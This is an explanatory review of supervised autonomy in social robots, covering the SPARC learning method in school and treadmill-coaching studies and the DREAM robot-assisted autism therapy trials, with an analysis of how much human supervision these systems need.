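The operator of a robot that moves around a home must also drive it. Olatunji, Kiselev and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver*, tested whether automating the driving would help. Twenty volunteers, almost all from a Swedish university, played caregivers visiting an older person through a telepresence robot, essentially a wheeled device for video calls. A Pepper robot stood in for the older person.

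In one mode, the volunteer steered with a mouse and the robot slowed down near obstacles, which is assisted teleoperation, level 3 on the ten-level scale. In the other, the volunteer clicked on a map and the robot found its own way, though the volunteer could take over steering at any time. Each volunteer did a simple task and a complex one in both modes. The simple task was to find the resident, exchange greetings and drive back to the charging station. The complex task was a safety check of the home, which included looking for a running tap, an open door and tripping hazards on the floor.

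Compared with manual steering, automatic driving lowered the average frustration rating from 2.0 to 1.5 on a five-point scale during the simple task, but raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 during the complex one. Twelve of the 20 volunteers switched from automatic to manual at some point, nine of them during the complex task. They switched sometimes because the robot was stuck or badly positioned, and sometimes because they weren't sure what it was doing.

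Olatunji and colleagues conclude that less automation improved performance when the task was complex. The volunteers' ratings of their own success fit that conclusion, but about as many completed the whole safety check with manual steering (10) as with automatic driving (11). In both modes, more than half missed the object on the floor that could have caused a fall.

A likely explanation is that the simple task consisted mostly of driving, so automating the driving removed most of the work. The safety check consisted mostly of looking, and automation gave the operator one more thing to monitor. Similarly, automating a robot coach's gestures and timing may help an operator who is busy controlling the robot, but do little for one who is struggling to work out how the user feels.

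Clinicians have also used telepresence with real patients. In a pilot at a community rehabilitation centre for older adults, three clinicians learned to operate a robot that combined video calls with a social robot. Two of them then used it in 23 sessions with 11 patients who had cognitive or movement impairments. Clinicians can evidently fit such a robot into ordinary appointments, although the pilot was too small to show whether patients recover better. Remote operation could save the clinician a journey, but each session still takes a clinician's time.

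### Remote operators of commercial robots

Companies are beginning to sell remote operation as part of a product. In October 2025, the robotics company 1X started taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for household chores. When NEO can't do a chore by itself, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee controls it remotely. The company presented this as a way to both finish the chore and teach the robot.

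Much commercial teleoperation serves only to collect training data. Workers repeatedly guide a robot through the same movement, such as folding a shirt or picking up a cup, so that a model can learn from the recordings. Some reportedly do this in eight-hour shifts.

Eight-hour shifts spent producing training data are poor evidence that anyone could hold conversations through a robot for that long, and the Fine Art Miracles sessions lasted 45 minutes. The main burdens of producing data are physical effort and monotony. The operator can usually discard a failed attempt and repeat it because no user is waiting for an answer, whereas an operator serving a user has to get each reply roughly right the first time and deal with the person's feelings about it.

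One session can both coach a person and collect training data, as it did with the treadmill coach, but the two aims can conflict. A robot needs examples of bad jokes to learn when jokes fail, and a tired runner would rather not hear them. An operator who is coaching somebody should put that person first, even if the recordings are less useful.

Training data also has to match what the robot can perceive. Miniota and colleagues note that researchers often throw away operators' data, and they recommend headset control partly because it captures natural speech and expression. But an operator may choose "slow down" after hearing a runner gasp. If the software receives only speed and heart rate, its training example won't include the reason for that choice. One solution is to show the operator only what the robot can sense, as the developers of one robot tutor did. Riek found that 11% of experiments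 restricted the operator in this way, while 91% restricted what the operator could make the robot do.

That restriction makes sense in a laboratory or a data-collection centre. With a real runner on the treadmill, it would withhold information the instructor might need to prevent an injury. A better approach is to let the instructor see and hear everything and mark the decisions that depended on something the robot could not sense.

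## Approving or rejecting the actions a robot proposes

Operators could do less if the robot learned from their choices during a session and began to make some of those choices itself. Researchers at Plymouth University introduced a method for this in 2015, called SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies). In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (2019), Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues were the first to use it with a robot that interacted with people, in this case schoolchildren. The treadmill coach used the method a year later.

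### How SPARC works

The robot starts with no policy of its own, and the operator runs it as in full teleoperation. Control then shifts step by step.

1. The operator picks an action on a tablet, such as "encourage", and the robot performs it.
2. The software stores that action along with a description of the situation at the time.
3. When a later situation resembles a stored one, the robot proposes the matching action on the tablet but doesn't perform it yet.
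4. The operator can accept the proposal, refuse it or choose something else. If the operator does nothing, the robot goes ahead after a short delay.
5. The software stores the operator's response, which affects what the robot proposes next.

The operator can also start an action at any time. Senft and colleagues compare the method to predictive text on a phone. The comparison works well, except that SPARC carries out a proposed action without the tap that a suggested word normally needs.

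The usual ways of training a robot are poorly suited to work with children or patients. In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions and learns from the results, so it has to make mistakes on real people, and a child who loses trust in it may not give it another chance. Researchers can instead record a hidden operator's sessions and train the software afterwards, but then nobody sees what the robot has learned until it runs alone. With SPARC, the operator sees what the robot proposes to do next, and a bad proposal does no harm if the operator rejects it in time.

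### Baking a simulated cake

In *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017) compared SPARC with interactive reinforcement learning, in which a person rewards or punishes the robot for what it has just done. Forty volunteers, most of whom knew little about machine learning, taught a simulated robot to bake a cake. The recipe had six steps and many ways to fail, such as putting the spoon in the oven. Each volunteer taught the robot three times with each method, and half started with SPARC.

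With SPARC, the robot looked at the object it was about to use and waited two seconds for a correction. The older method let volunteers steer the robot towards an object but gave them only partial control over what it did.

In the first session, volunteers using SPARC spent a median of 9 minutes teaching, compared with 16 minutes for those using the older method, and their robots got further with the cake. They also reported a lower workload, with an average NASA-TLX score after the first method tried of 9.0 for SPARC and 12.9 for the older method, apparently on a scale up to 20. Afterwards, 38 of the 40 volunteers said they preferred SPARC, and half of all the volunteers gave reasons related to control. Ten found the older method more natural, and some of them said this was because people learn from their mistakes.

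The older method may have done unusually badly. Only five of the 40 volunteers taught the robot the whole recipe with it, compared with 12 of 13 in the original study, whose volunteers knew more about machine learning. Senft and colleagues also had to rebuild the task from a published description. Even with SPARC, the robot still couldn't bake the cake at the end of about a third of the sessions.

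A comparison with full teleoperation would have been more useful to someone running a clinic, since that is what SPARC would replace. Supervising was also easier in the simulated kitchen because nothing else happened during the two seconds in which the volunteer decided, whereas a child or a runner would keep going while the supervisor decided.

### The school study

In the 2019 study, 75 children aged eight to ten from two primary schools in Plymouth each played a game about food webs. They played on a large touchscreen, with NAO, a small humanoid robot, on the other side. The child had to keep ten animals from running out of energy by dragging them to the right food. A round ended when three animals had run out of energy.

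The robot could encourage or congratulate the child, repeat the rules, point something out, or move an animal close to its food as a hint. It had 655 possible actions, counting every combination of animal and item. The software described each moment with 210 numbers, including the animals' energy, the distances between items, and the time since the child or robot last acted.

Because 210 numbers described each moment, almost any two moments differed in some irrelevant way. So when the operator chose an action, she also marked on the tablet which things it concerned, such as the mouse and the wheat. The software then used only the numbers relevant to those things to compare later moments with that one.

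There were three groups of 25 children. In the passive group, the robot gave instructions at the start and no help during the game. In the supervised group, an operator taught the robot with SPARC. In the autonomous group, the robot used what it had learned from the supervised sessions, and the software accepted every proposal automatically.

A single psychology PhD student, not a schoolteacher, did all the teaching. She knew little about machine learning and nothing about the study's hypotheses. After she practised with two children, the researchers wiped the robot's memory. She and another researcher stayed in the room with all three groups, out of the children's sight.

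### What the children gained

Children with either active robot, supervised or autonomous, found more of the 25 correct pairings of animal and food than children with the passive robot, and there was no sign of a difference between the two active groups. Senft (2018) reports in *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision* that game results improved by 10 to 30% in both.

The evidence on how long the children kept their animals alive is weaker. The supervised group did better than the passive group, but the autonomous group's advantage fell just short of the researchers' threshold, and the test across all three groups was inconclusive.

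The extra discoveries didn't show up in the knowledge tests. Senft and colleagues measured learning as the share of a child's missing knowledge that the child picked up:

learning gain = (final score − first score) / (maximum score − first score).

The average gain was 0.12 with the passive robot, 0.11 with the supervised one and 0.14 with the autonomous one, and the analysis favoured no difference between them. Each child played for only about eight minutes in total, so the game itself may have taught them whatever they could learn in that time.

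The children therefore did no measurably worse when the operator was taken out of the loop, but having a helpful robot didn't measurably improve their test results. Senft and colleagues add that hand-written rules, or even random actions, might have helped with the game just as much, though they tested neither.

The robot copied the operator's timing better than her choice of actions. Like her, it tended to congratulate a child about two seconds after the child fed an animal. *LEADOR* (Winkle and Senft, 2021), which looks back on this study and the treadmill coach, describes the frequency of the robot's actions as similar to the operator's, but the original tests found clear differences for four of the five main types of action.

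### Why the operator kept pressing buttons

SPARC is supposed to save the operator work as its proposals improve, and an earlier test, in which a second robot played the child, had suggested that it would. In the schools, the operator accepted and refused about as many proposals with the last child as with the first, and she started about as many actions herself. None of the three counts showed a significant trend over the 25 sessions.

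Yet she said the work had become easier. By the end, she could type notes on a laptop at the start of a session while monitoring the tablet. Her diary helps explain this apparent contradiction.

In the first three sessions she mostly ignored the proposals and concentrated on getting the robot to behave well. She refused everything to keep out bad suggestions, and wrote that she was dismissing them "more than I actually want to". From about the fourth session she paid more attention to the proposals but still found the robot "a bit overwhelming". From about the twelfth she let it carry out many of them. Even then, she noticed that it often suggested good things and that she was "auto-skipping them". After many sessions she still tended to refuse proposals "even when they are valid".

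Senft and colleagues conclude that the robot proposed actions too often, which left its supervisor too little time to judge each one. They published a log of one minute with the 23rd child, in which the robot made eight proposals. The supervisor accepted two, replaced two with hints about food, and responded to the other four by telling the robot to wait. She answered seven of the eight within three seconds.

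One of those refusals was about timing. When the robot proposed congratulating the child, she told it to wait, then chose "congratulate" herself a second and a half later.

Whether proposals save the operator work depends on how long she takes to check one compared with choosing an action unaided. In that minute, she checked eight proposals, and two of them spared her from choosing an action herself. If choosing an action takes three times as long as checking a proposal, those two saved her the time of six checks, but she made eight, so she would have been slightly better off without the proposals. A robot that made only four proposals, including the two good ones, would have saved her time.

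Winkle and Senft report that the operator noticed the robot rarely started certain actions, so she used those actions more towards the end to make sure it learned them. This may partly explain why the number of actions she started herself stayed flat. Another operator, less concerned with teaching the robot, might have produced a different pattern.

The diary also shows the risk of relying on either kind of evidence alone. The number of button presses didn't fall, but each press became easier with practice. An operator who skips or approves proposals by reflex isn't judging them. Skipping by reflex doesn't harm the children, but the software records a refusal of what may have been a good idea.

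### Ten runners and one instructor

In the schools, SPARC needed just over three hours of teaching, but each child met the robot only once. The treadmill coach had to work with the same people for weeks and adapt to each of them. Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues (2020) chose the running programme for *Couch to 5km robot coach* partly because it is simple and rather boring, which makes the coach's encouragement matter more.

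The fitness instructor helped design the robot before he taught it. In six meetings totalling 12.5 hours, he and the researchers worked out what the robot should sense, what it could do and what the tablet should look like. He also wrote the robot's lines.

Ten runners aged 26 to 60 took part, and one dropped out midway. In their first eight sessions, they alternated between a robot that the instructor was teaching and one that followed fixed rules he had helped to write. The researchers labelled one robot orange and the other purple and told the runners that the two were programmed differently, but not how. For the next 9 to 13 sessions, each runner had only the robot that the instructor was teaching. The researchers then switched that robot to autonomous mode for two sessions without telling the runners, before bringing back the rule-based robot for comparison.

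Winkle and colleagues count 28 fully autonomous sessions across nine runners. Winkle (2020), in *Expert-Informed Design and Automation of Persuasive, Socially Assistive Robots*, counts 32 autonomous sessions in all, after 151 teaching sessions. If each session took about half an hour, the instructor supervised for roughly 75 hours to produce about 16 hours of autonomous coaching. That would be worthwhile only if the robot could then coach other people. The study didn't test this, because everyone who ran with the autonomous robot had also helped to train it.

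The autonomous robot used its actions in much the same proportions as it had under the instructor. Its mix of actions also differed significantly (p < 0.01) between two runners who the instructor thought needed different kinds of support, while the rule-based robot treated the two almost identically. Runners noticed an improvement too. One said the robot now gave more accurate feedback, such as telling them to slow down when they were really tired.

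These results are encouraging but preliminary. The autonomous sessions all came late in the programme, when the runners knew both the robot and the instructor well, so the study can't show how the robot would handle a nervous beginner in week one. The instructor was also sympathetic to the robot he was judging. He had spent months training it and told the researchers it felt "more of a colleague than a tool".

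The robot most clearly saved the instructor time when his appointments overlapped, which nobody had planned. As the runs got harder, he began to spend longer stretching with each runner afterwards, so he would start the next runner warming up with the robot while he finished with the previous one. Winkle and Senft take this as evidence that experts change how they work once they know what a robot will do.

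### How the coach picked its next proposal

The software applied the same rule twice, once to choose the type of action and once to choose its style. Twice a second, it described the situation with 20 numbers between 0 and 1, or 18 after the researchers dropped facial tracking. It compared each new description *x* with every stored description *y*:

similarity = 1 − [(*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *y*ₙ)²] / *n*,

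where *n* is the number of features. In words, similarity is 1 minus the mean squared difference.

Each stored example also carried a reward. This was +1 if the instructor had started the action or accepted it, 0 if he had left the proposal unanswered, and −1 if he had refused it. For each possible action, the software found the single most similar example and calculated

expected reward = similarity × stored reward.

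It then proposed the action with the highest expected reward, provided that this was above a threshold, which the software adjusted as examples accumulated.

Suppose the robot coach uses only three features and the instructor once had it praise a runner. The table compares that moment with the present one.

| Feature | When the instructor chose praise | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the robot's last action, divided by 60 seconds | 45 seconds: 0.75 | 15 seconds: 0.25 |
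| Speed, divided by twice the runner's average | At the average: 0.50 | 20% slower: 0.40 |
| Heart rate, divided by twice the resting rate, capped at 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The differences are 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Their squares add up to 0.26, and dividing by 3 gives about 0.087, so the similarity is about 0.91. The instructor started the earlier action, so its reward is +1 and the expected reward for praise is also about 0.91.

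Now suppose the closest example of a joke is one the instructor refused, in a situation with a similarity of 0.99. The expected reward for a joke is then −0.99. If the closest example of sympathy is one he left unanswered, its expected reward is 0, no matter how similar the situation is. Praise has a clearly higher expected reward than either, so the robot proposes it.

But the two moments are quite different. The robot has just spoken and the runner is tiring, whereas the instructor had waited three times as long before praising someone who was running well.

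### Why it never learned to stay silent

Winkle and colleagues found the same fault in the real coach, which learned what to do and for whom, but not when. The software produced a suggestion every time it received a new description, twice a second, and adjusting the threshold made no difference.

The researchers had already limited proposals to one every 10 seconds to avoid overwhelming the instructor. This was still too often when the robot ran autonomously, so they lengthened the interval to 30 seconds, matching the rule-based coach. Apart from the programme's fixed announcements, when the autonomous robot spoke therefore depended largely on a timer. In *World's first robotic personal trainer guides gym-goers through exercise programme*, UWE Bristol credited the robot with learning when to offer praise, but its researchers said the robot hadn't mastered this.

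Winkle and colleagues suspect that the algorithm was too simple and had no proper way to represent doing nothing. The formula hardly ever gives a similarity far below 1, which may be a more specific reason why the threshold failed, though this is an inference that they did not test.

In the example, the similarity was 0.91 with three features. The real coach used 18. If the other 15 were the same on both occasions, the sum of squares would still be 0.26, but the software would divide it by 18 instead of three, giving a similarity of about 0.99. Many of the features would match, because eight of the 18, including the personality scores, never changed for a given runner.

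Even unrelated situations would have high similarity scores. Two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of one sixth, so if the eight fixed features matched and the other ten were random, the similarity would average about 0.91. The software also searched for the closest example of each action, which raises the average further. As long as at least one action had a close example with a reward of +1, the best expected reward would be near 1, and a threshold would have to fall within a very narrow range to block anything.

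This can't be the whole explanation, because the school robot also proposed too many actions. It compared situations only on the features that the operator had marked as relevant, which should reduce the problem. In the running example, comparing only the time since the last action gives a similarity of 0.75.

The lack of examples of silence was probably at least as important. In a half-hour session, the coach's software described the situation 3,600 times. An instructor who acts every 30 seconds makes only 60 choices that the software can store. At nearly all the other moments, the instructor was content for the robot to say nothing, but the software stored an example of that only when he refused a proposal.

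One remedy would be to store some of these quiet moments as examples of an action called "wait", with a reward of +1. If the instructor had once left a tiring runner alone 15 seconds after the robot last spoke, "wait" would have an expected reward close to 1 in the example above. That is higher than the 0.91 for praise, so the robot would keep quiet. The designers would still need to check that the instructor was choosing silence at those moments and not just looking elsewhere.

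### What an unanswered proposal means

When an operator lets a proposal through, the robot performs the action and the log looks the same whatever the operator's reason. The operator may have agreed with the proposal, thought it too harmless to bother refusing, been watching the runner instead of the tablet, or run out of time to decide.

Supervisors sometimes stay silent on purpose. In the kitchen study, 37.5% of the volunteers let the robot bake the whole cake without giving it any commands, to check that it was ready. They were paying close attention and had nothing to correct.

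The three systems assigned different rewards when the supervisor stayed silent about an action. In the kitchen study, an uncorrected action earned 0.25, half the reward for an action the volunteer had commanded. In the school study, silence seems to have counted as full acceptance, since the published flow chart has only two outcomes for a proposal, +1 and −1. For the treadmill coach, silence earned a reward of 0.

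In the kitchen study, Senft and colleagues warned that when an inattentive teacher lets an action through, the positive reward makes the robot more likely to propose it again, and the teacher has to correct it later. They concluded that the teacher must be attentive at all times. That is difficult over a half-hour run, let alone a working day.

The reward of 0 used for the treadmill coach avoids rewarding lapses, but it also teaches the robot to stop doing things the instructor silently approves of. Suppose the instructor is happy with the robot's praise and lets it through without responding. The next time the runner is in nearly the same situation, the closest example of praise has a reward of 0, so its expected reward is also 0. The robot will then favour any other action that the instructor once accepted, even in a less similar situation.

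Acceptances and refusals are easier to interpret, but still ambiguous. Winkle points out that the instructor might accept a proposal he would never have thought of himself, and the software rewards it exactly as if it were his own idea. She also notes that his mood and tiredness could affect his answers. Her method assumes that such effects average out over many examples.

In both studies, the operators were still refusing many proposals at the end of training, yet they judged the robots' behaviour appropriate when the robots then ran alone. Winkle and Senft leave open whether the operators would have objected to the refused actions if they hadn't had a button for refusing them. The instructor might not have, since he said that the robot's suggestions weren't always what he would have said, but that this didn't make them wrong.

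The school figures support the same conclusion. The robot performed about 49 actions per child under supervision and 56 without it, judging by the sample sizes in the timing analysis. Many of the operator's refusals must have replaced one reasonable remark with another, or delayed it slightly, and the children did no worse when the robot acted unsupervised.

Senft and colleagues recommend SPARC for sensitive settings on the grounds that the teacher vets each action before the robot performs it, but SPARC only gives the teacher a chance to do so, since unanswered proposals go ahead. People tend to check an automated system less closely once they expect it to be right, so an unanswered proposal is probably weakest as evidence of approval when the robot has become good at choosing actions. A gym that wants to know whether its instructor is supervising should count the proposals he answered,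 not the ones that went ahead.

### Jokes and calls to speed up

Unanswered proposals matter most for the actions that the instructor kept out of his rule-based coach. A rule might have the robot tell the runner to speed up whenever their speed is below average and their heart rate is moderate. But the runner may have slowed down because of a sore knee, which the coach's sensors could not detect. Whether a joke is suitable depends on the runner's mood and how they took the last one. An instructor standing nearby can react to a limp or a scowl without having listed in advance every reason not to take the action.

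Winkle and the instructor were even more cautious about running technique. They left all advice on it to the instructor, because measuring it would have needed a complex model of the runner's movements and a wrong correction could cause an injury.

The robot coach that learned from the instructor could make jokes and tell runners to speed up. Learning from examples means the instructor doesn't have to put his judgement into words, and it can capture some things that a general rule would miss. For example, if he joked only with the runners who enjoyed it, the stored personality scores would help the robot find the right examples.

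The stored examples still leave out whatever the robot can't sense. If the instructor rejects "speed up" because he sees a runner limping, the robot may later avoid suggesting it to a healthy runner with the same speed and heart rate. It may also suggest it to an injured runner whose readings resemble a past success. The instructor could spot this gap by reading a fixed rule, but here he would have to go through many stored examples to find it. The autonomous sessions don't show that the robot can make such decisions safely without him, because he was in the gym throughout.

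A simple change to SPARC would deal with much of this. The robot could still give praise unless the instructor refuses it, since the worst likely result is an awkward moment. But it could say "speed up" only after he taps "accept", and the proposal would expire if he doesn't. He would have to answer a few more proposals in each session, but if he looked away at the wrong moment, the runner would only miss a call to go faster.

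## Therapist supervision in robot therapy for autism

DREAM, a project funded by the European Commission from 2014 to 2019, tested supervised autonomy in clinical trials. Its members wanted a robot that could lead exercises with young autistic children while a therapist checked its decisions. Some of them also developed SPARC.

The exercises come from applied behaviour analysis, a structured therapy that rewards a child for behaviour the therapist wants to encourage. An adult gives an instruction such as "Do as I do!", waits for the child to respond, then praises the child or asks for another try. Therapists, teachers or parents usually do this one-to-one. *Robot-Enhanced Therapy* (Cao, Esteban and colleagues, 2019) cites this workload as a reason to use a robot. Daniel David, rector of the Romanian university that ran the trials, puts more weight on keeping children interested. In Agerpres'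 *UBB researchers show how to use robots in therapy for autistic children* (2026), he says that therapy can take several sessions a week for months or years, and that the robot doesn't replace the therapist.

The project used a NAO, the same small humanoid robot that Senft and colleagues used in schools. The therapy targeted imitation, turn-taking and joint attention (looking at what another person is looking at).

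### From the cameras to the robot's reply

The child sat at a table fitted with three ordinary cameras and two Kinects, which also measure depth. Autistic children often dislike unfamiliar clothing and equipment, so the child wore no sensors. According to *The DREAM Dataset* (Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2020), the software processed data from the table's sensors 25 times a second to extract the position of the upper body, the direction of the head and eyes, facial expression, the location of toys and the direction of sounds.

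For example, the robot might wave and ask the child to copy it. The software tracks the child's joints and compares their movement with recordings that therapists have labelled. It then gives each behaviour it can recognise a probability, perhaps 0.8 for waving and 0.1 for covering the eyes. A further stage combines these probabilities with what has happened so far in the session to estimate the child's performance, engagement and motivation.

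The robot normally follows a script written by therapists. For example, it says "Well done!" if the child waved and "Try again!" if not. When the child seems to have lost interest, the software pauses the script and tries to win back the child's attention. A separate part of the program makes the robot blink, shift slightly and turn its head towards things so it looks alive.

The software shows the chosen action to a supervising therapist, who can refuse it and pick another before the robot performs it. In this approve-or-veto supervision, the veto is important because the robot's feedback is the treatment. If the robot says "Well done!" to a child who was pushing a toy away, it rewards the wrong behaviour.

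In real sessions, the software identified facial expressions correctly only about 64% of the time, partly because children tend to show several emotions at once. Current software would probably do better, but someone who knows the child can still recognise frustration more easily than software can.

Cao and colleagues also planned an alarm that would go off when the robot reached a technical limit or an ethical problem arose. In 2019, that part of the system only kept a log and connected to the therapist's screen. The supervisor therefore had to watch for mistakes instead of waiting for an alert.

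### Which decisions stayed with therapists

Therapists made many of the important decisions before the session, when they chose the skills, wrote the scripts and set the levels of difficulty. At the easiest level of joint attention, for example, the robot looked at a picture, pointed to it and said "Look!" At the hardest level, it only looked at the picture. Each child started at a level based on an assessment and moved up after mastering it.

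In the clinic trial, the robot judged each of the child's attempts at an exercise, gave scripted feedback and kept the exercise moving. Two therapists were in the room. One sat behind the child, checked how the software had interpreted the child's behaviour and corrected the robot's response if necessary. The other sat at the side of the table and stepped in with a prompt if the child failed an exercise three times.

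On its website, the DREAM project describes robots that could work autonomously "for limited periods" under a psychotherapist's supervision, without giving a length. A rough estimate can be made from the recordings. Billing and colleagues count 3,121 of them, covering 306 hours with either a robot or a human partner, so the average recording lasted just under six minutes. Each recording seems to correspond to one part of a visit, and a whole visit typically took 32 minutes. The robot therefore probably ran for several minutes at a time if nobody corrected it, and two adults were watching during that time.

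The robot did not learn during the trial. Billing and colleagues could have added a learning method to the system, but they kept the robot's behaviour fixed so that every child would get the same treatment. The supervisor's corrections therefore helped the child at that moment but did not improve the robot's later decisions.

### The clinic trial

*Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials. It appeared in *Science Robotics* in December 2025, more than six years after the project ended. In the clinic trial, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 years came twice a week for 12 sessions, of which four were assessments and eight were treatment.

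Half the children did the exercises with the supervised robot and half with a human therapist following the same script. David and colleagues found that outcomes were equivalent in the two groups and that children engaged significantly more with the robot. According to The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026), engagement meant smiling and making eye contact.

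More engagement is an advantage if it lasts. Eight sessions are too few to show whether it does, since David has in mind therapy lasting months or years and a robot may be most interesting in the first few weeks. A child who smiles at a robot also hasn't necessarily become more comfortable with people, which is the purpose of the therapy.

The DREAM project's interim report *D2.3.2 Tasks for social robots (supervised autonomous version) on developing social skills* (2018) gives some idea of how much the children changed. It analysed 27 of them and reported improvement over time as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of variation in scores associated with one factor after excluding variation explained by the others.

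| Skill, at the easiest level | Improvement over time, both groups together (partial eta squared) |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.47 |
| Turn-taking: sorting pictures | 0.32 |
| Turn-taking: continuing a pattern | 0.29 |
| Turn-taking: saying what one likes | 0.15 |
| Joint attention | No significant improvement |

These changes are large by the usual standards, but they describe the two groups together, so they do not measure the difference between a robot and a human partner. The interim report found no significant difference between the groups in any of the three main skills individually. It did find one in the children's combined progress through the levels of difficulty (p = 0.008), but described the sample as still too small to test for equivalence.

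### The trial in schools

In the other trial, David and colleagues replaced the clinic equipment with a simpler set-up for schools or homes. The 63 children, whose average age was 5.9 years, attended five sessions, and their outcomes were again equivalent to those of standard treatment.

Mazel and Matu (2019), in *DREAM Lite*, describe the simpler set-up as a NAO and a tablet, with no cameras or other sensors around the table. They acknowledge that removing the sensors "greatly reduced the decision-making capabilities of the robot". The therapist beside the child now operated the robot as well, so a separate operator was unnecessary. The robot still gave the instructions and feedback, but it relied much more on the therapist to judge what the child had done, which made the set-up closer to full teleoperation than to the arrangement in the clinic.

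The classroom robot was less autonomous than the laboratory robot, so the two trials do not show a progression toward robots that need less oversight in ordinary classrooms.

There is also some doubt about what "standard treatment" meant. The DREAM project's *D8.5 DREAM Lite System* (2019) describes what appears to be the same trial at an earlier stage, with 68 children in ten schools and other institutions in Cluj-Napoca, Romania. Three of the five sessions were treatment sessions, each lasting about half an hour. The comparison group spent two weeks on a waiting list while continuing their normal special education, so they did not do the same exercises with a human partner.

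At the end, the children who had used the robot were significantly better at imitation than those on the waiting list. Their parents also reported more improvement in social skills, but their teachers and therapists did not. That is a reason for caution, because parents presumably knew whether their child had been working with a robot. But two groups can easily end up with similar scores after only 90 minutes of treatment, because neither has had time to change much.

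### Adding a robot to another therapy

A Dutch trial tested whether adding a robot improves a therapy that a human therapist is already giving. The therapy, Pivotal Response Treatment, teaches social communication by building on whatever motivates the child. In *Pivotal Response Treatment with and without robot-assistance for children with autism*, van den Berk-Smeekens, de Korte and colleagues (2021) assigned 73 children aged three to eight to the treatment alone (25 children), the treatment with a robot (25) or usual care (23).

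After 20 weeks, parents' and teachers' ratings of social communication did not differ significantly between the groups, nor did ratings of general functioning by assessors who did not know which treatment each child had received. Three months later, the children who had worked with the robot showed the largest gains. This is encouraging, and the trial was much longer than either Romanian trial. But it was exploratory, and an advantage that appears only at follow-up needs to be replicated before clinics rely on it.

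Comparing groups with and without a robot can show whether a robot is worth adding, but not how much supervision it needs, because no group had the same robot with less supervision. The Romanian trials have the same limitation.

### What equivalence can and can't show

To test for equivalence, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference between two treatments they would consider unimportant, and check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within it. Suppose imitation scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.1. An interval from −0.06 to 0.08 would establish equivalence, but one from −0.15 to 0.12 would not, even though it includes zero, because the robot might still be worse by more than the margin.

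Equivalence also means little unless the standard treatment worked. The Star reports that the researchers pointed out that the study had no group without therapy. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the two treatments were equally good or equally weak, since young children may improve in six weeks through practice or by getting older.

Even taken at face value, the clinic result applies to a supervised robot. Billing and colleagues explain that supervision kept the robot's behaviour reliable when the software misjudged what a child had done. The better the supervision, the less the robot's mistakes could affect the results.

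If the software misjudges 20 of a child's 100 attempts and the supervisor catches 18 of those errors, the child receives two wrong replies. An unsupervised robot that made only two mistakes would give the child the same experience and presumably the same test scores. A clinic couldn't tell from those scores which robot it had, but if it removed the supervisor from the first robot, the child would get 20 wrong replies instead of two.

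Rare harms are a further problem because they barely change average scores. Based on Billing and colleagues' attendance figures, the robot group had roughly 200 treatment sessions. If nothing serious went wrong in any of them, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the true rate at 3 divided by 200, or 1.5% of sessions (with 95% confidence, and treating the sessions as independent). At that rate, a clinic running 20 sessions a week would have a serious incident about every three weeks on average. The true rate may well be far lower, but a trial of this size can't establish that, and these sessions had a supervisor.

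None of this suggests that the robot was dangerous. Its worst likely mistake was to praise or correct a child wrongly, and a therapist at the table could put that right. Lighter supervision may be safe for such exercises, but the trials didn't test it.

### How to test lighter supervision

Before building its autonomous system, the DREAM project had an operator control the robot remotely in sessions with 11 children, who also had sessions with a human partner. The robot did as well as the human or better on turn-taking, especially with children who had started with weaker skills. On joint attention, the two were similar for most children, and most could already imitate well before the sessions began. The remote-control study and the clinic trial of the autonomous system used different designs and different children, so we can learn little about supervision by comparing their results.

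A proper trial would keep the robot, the script and the therapist at the table the same across groups, and randomise only what the supervisor does. The supervisor could watch and veto as before in one group, wait next door until the robot or the therapist called in another, and review the recording afterwards in a third.

Researchers could do some of this work before exposing any child to a less supervised robot. When a supervisor replaces an action, the system can log the software's original choice. Therapists who don't know which choices the supervisor overruled could then watch the video and judge whether each original choice would have been acceptable. Counting overrides would not be enough, because the operator in Senft and colleagues' school study refused many reasonable suggestions. The public DREAM dataset includes the children's movements and gaze but not the robot's proposals or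 the supervisor's corrections, so outsiders can't use it for this analysis.

Before the trial, the researchers would have to define harmful errors. Praising the wrong movement might be a minor error, and continuing an exercise while a child is distressed might be a major one. Observers would count both kinds in every group, including errors that never triggered a call for help. To protect the children, the therapist at the table should be able to stop the robot at any time. Because the therapist could step in, the trial would only show whether the clinic can do without the second adult.

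It would need many more children than the Romanian trials had. To show that lighter supervision is not worse by more than a margin *d*, measured in standard deviations of the outcome, each group needs roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

children. This gives the trial an 80% chance of success if supervision really makes no difference. For a margin of 0.3, the answer is about 175 children per group, compared with 69 in the whole clinic trial. Adjusting for the children's starting scores would bring the number down somewhat. Counting mistakes in each reply would need far fewer children, because a single session contains dozens of replies. A sensible programme would probably start there.

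### Counting the adults in the room

Mazel and Matu write that the project aimed to reduce the workload of therapists, psychologists and teachers by letting the robot take over parts of the session. Counting the adults per child is a simple way to check whether it did.

| Arrangement | Who leads the exercise | Who else is needed | Adults per child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary one-to-one therapy | Therapist | Nobody | 1 |
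| Clinic trial, human partner | Therapist | Therapist at the side of the table | 2 |
| Clinic trial, robot partner | Robot | Therapist at the side of the table, and a supervisor behind the child | 2 |
| Simplified set-up for schools | Robot | Therapist, who also works the tablet | 1 |

In the clinic trial, robot therapy required one more adult than ordinary one-to-one therapy. The robot led the exercise, but someone had to supervise it. Over eight typical visits of 32 minutes, this adds more than four hours of a therapist's time per child, not counting camera setup and calibration.

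The simplified set-up again needed only one adult, but it gave up most of the robot's autonomy. That adult also had to control the robot and attend to the child at the same time. Mazel and Matu say the tablet lets the therapist keep enough attention on the child. That may be right, though some of the operators interviewed for *Beyond the Session* found it hard to do both.

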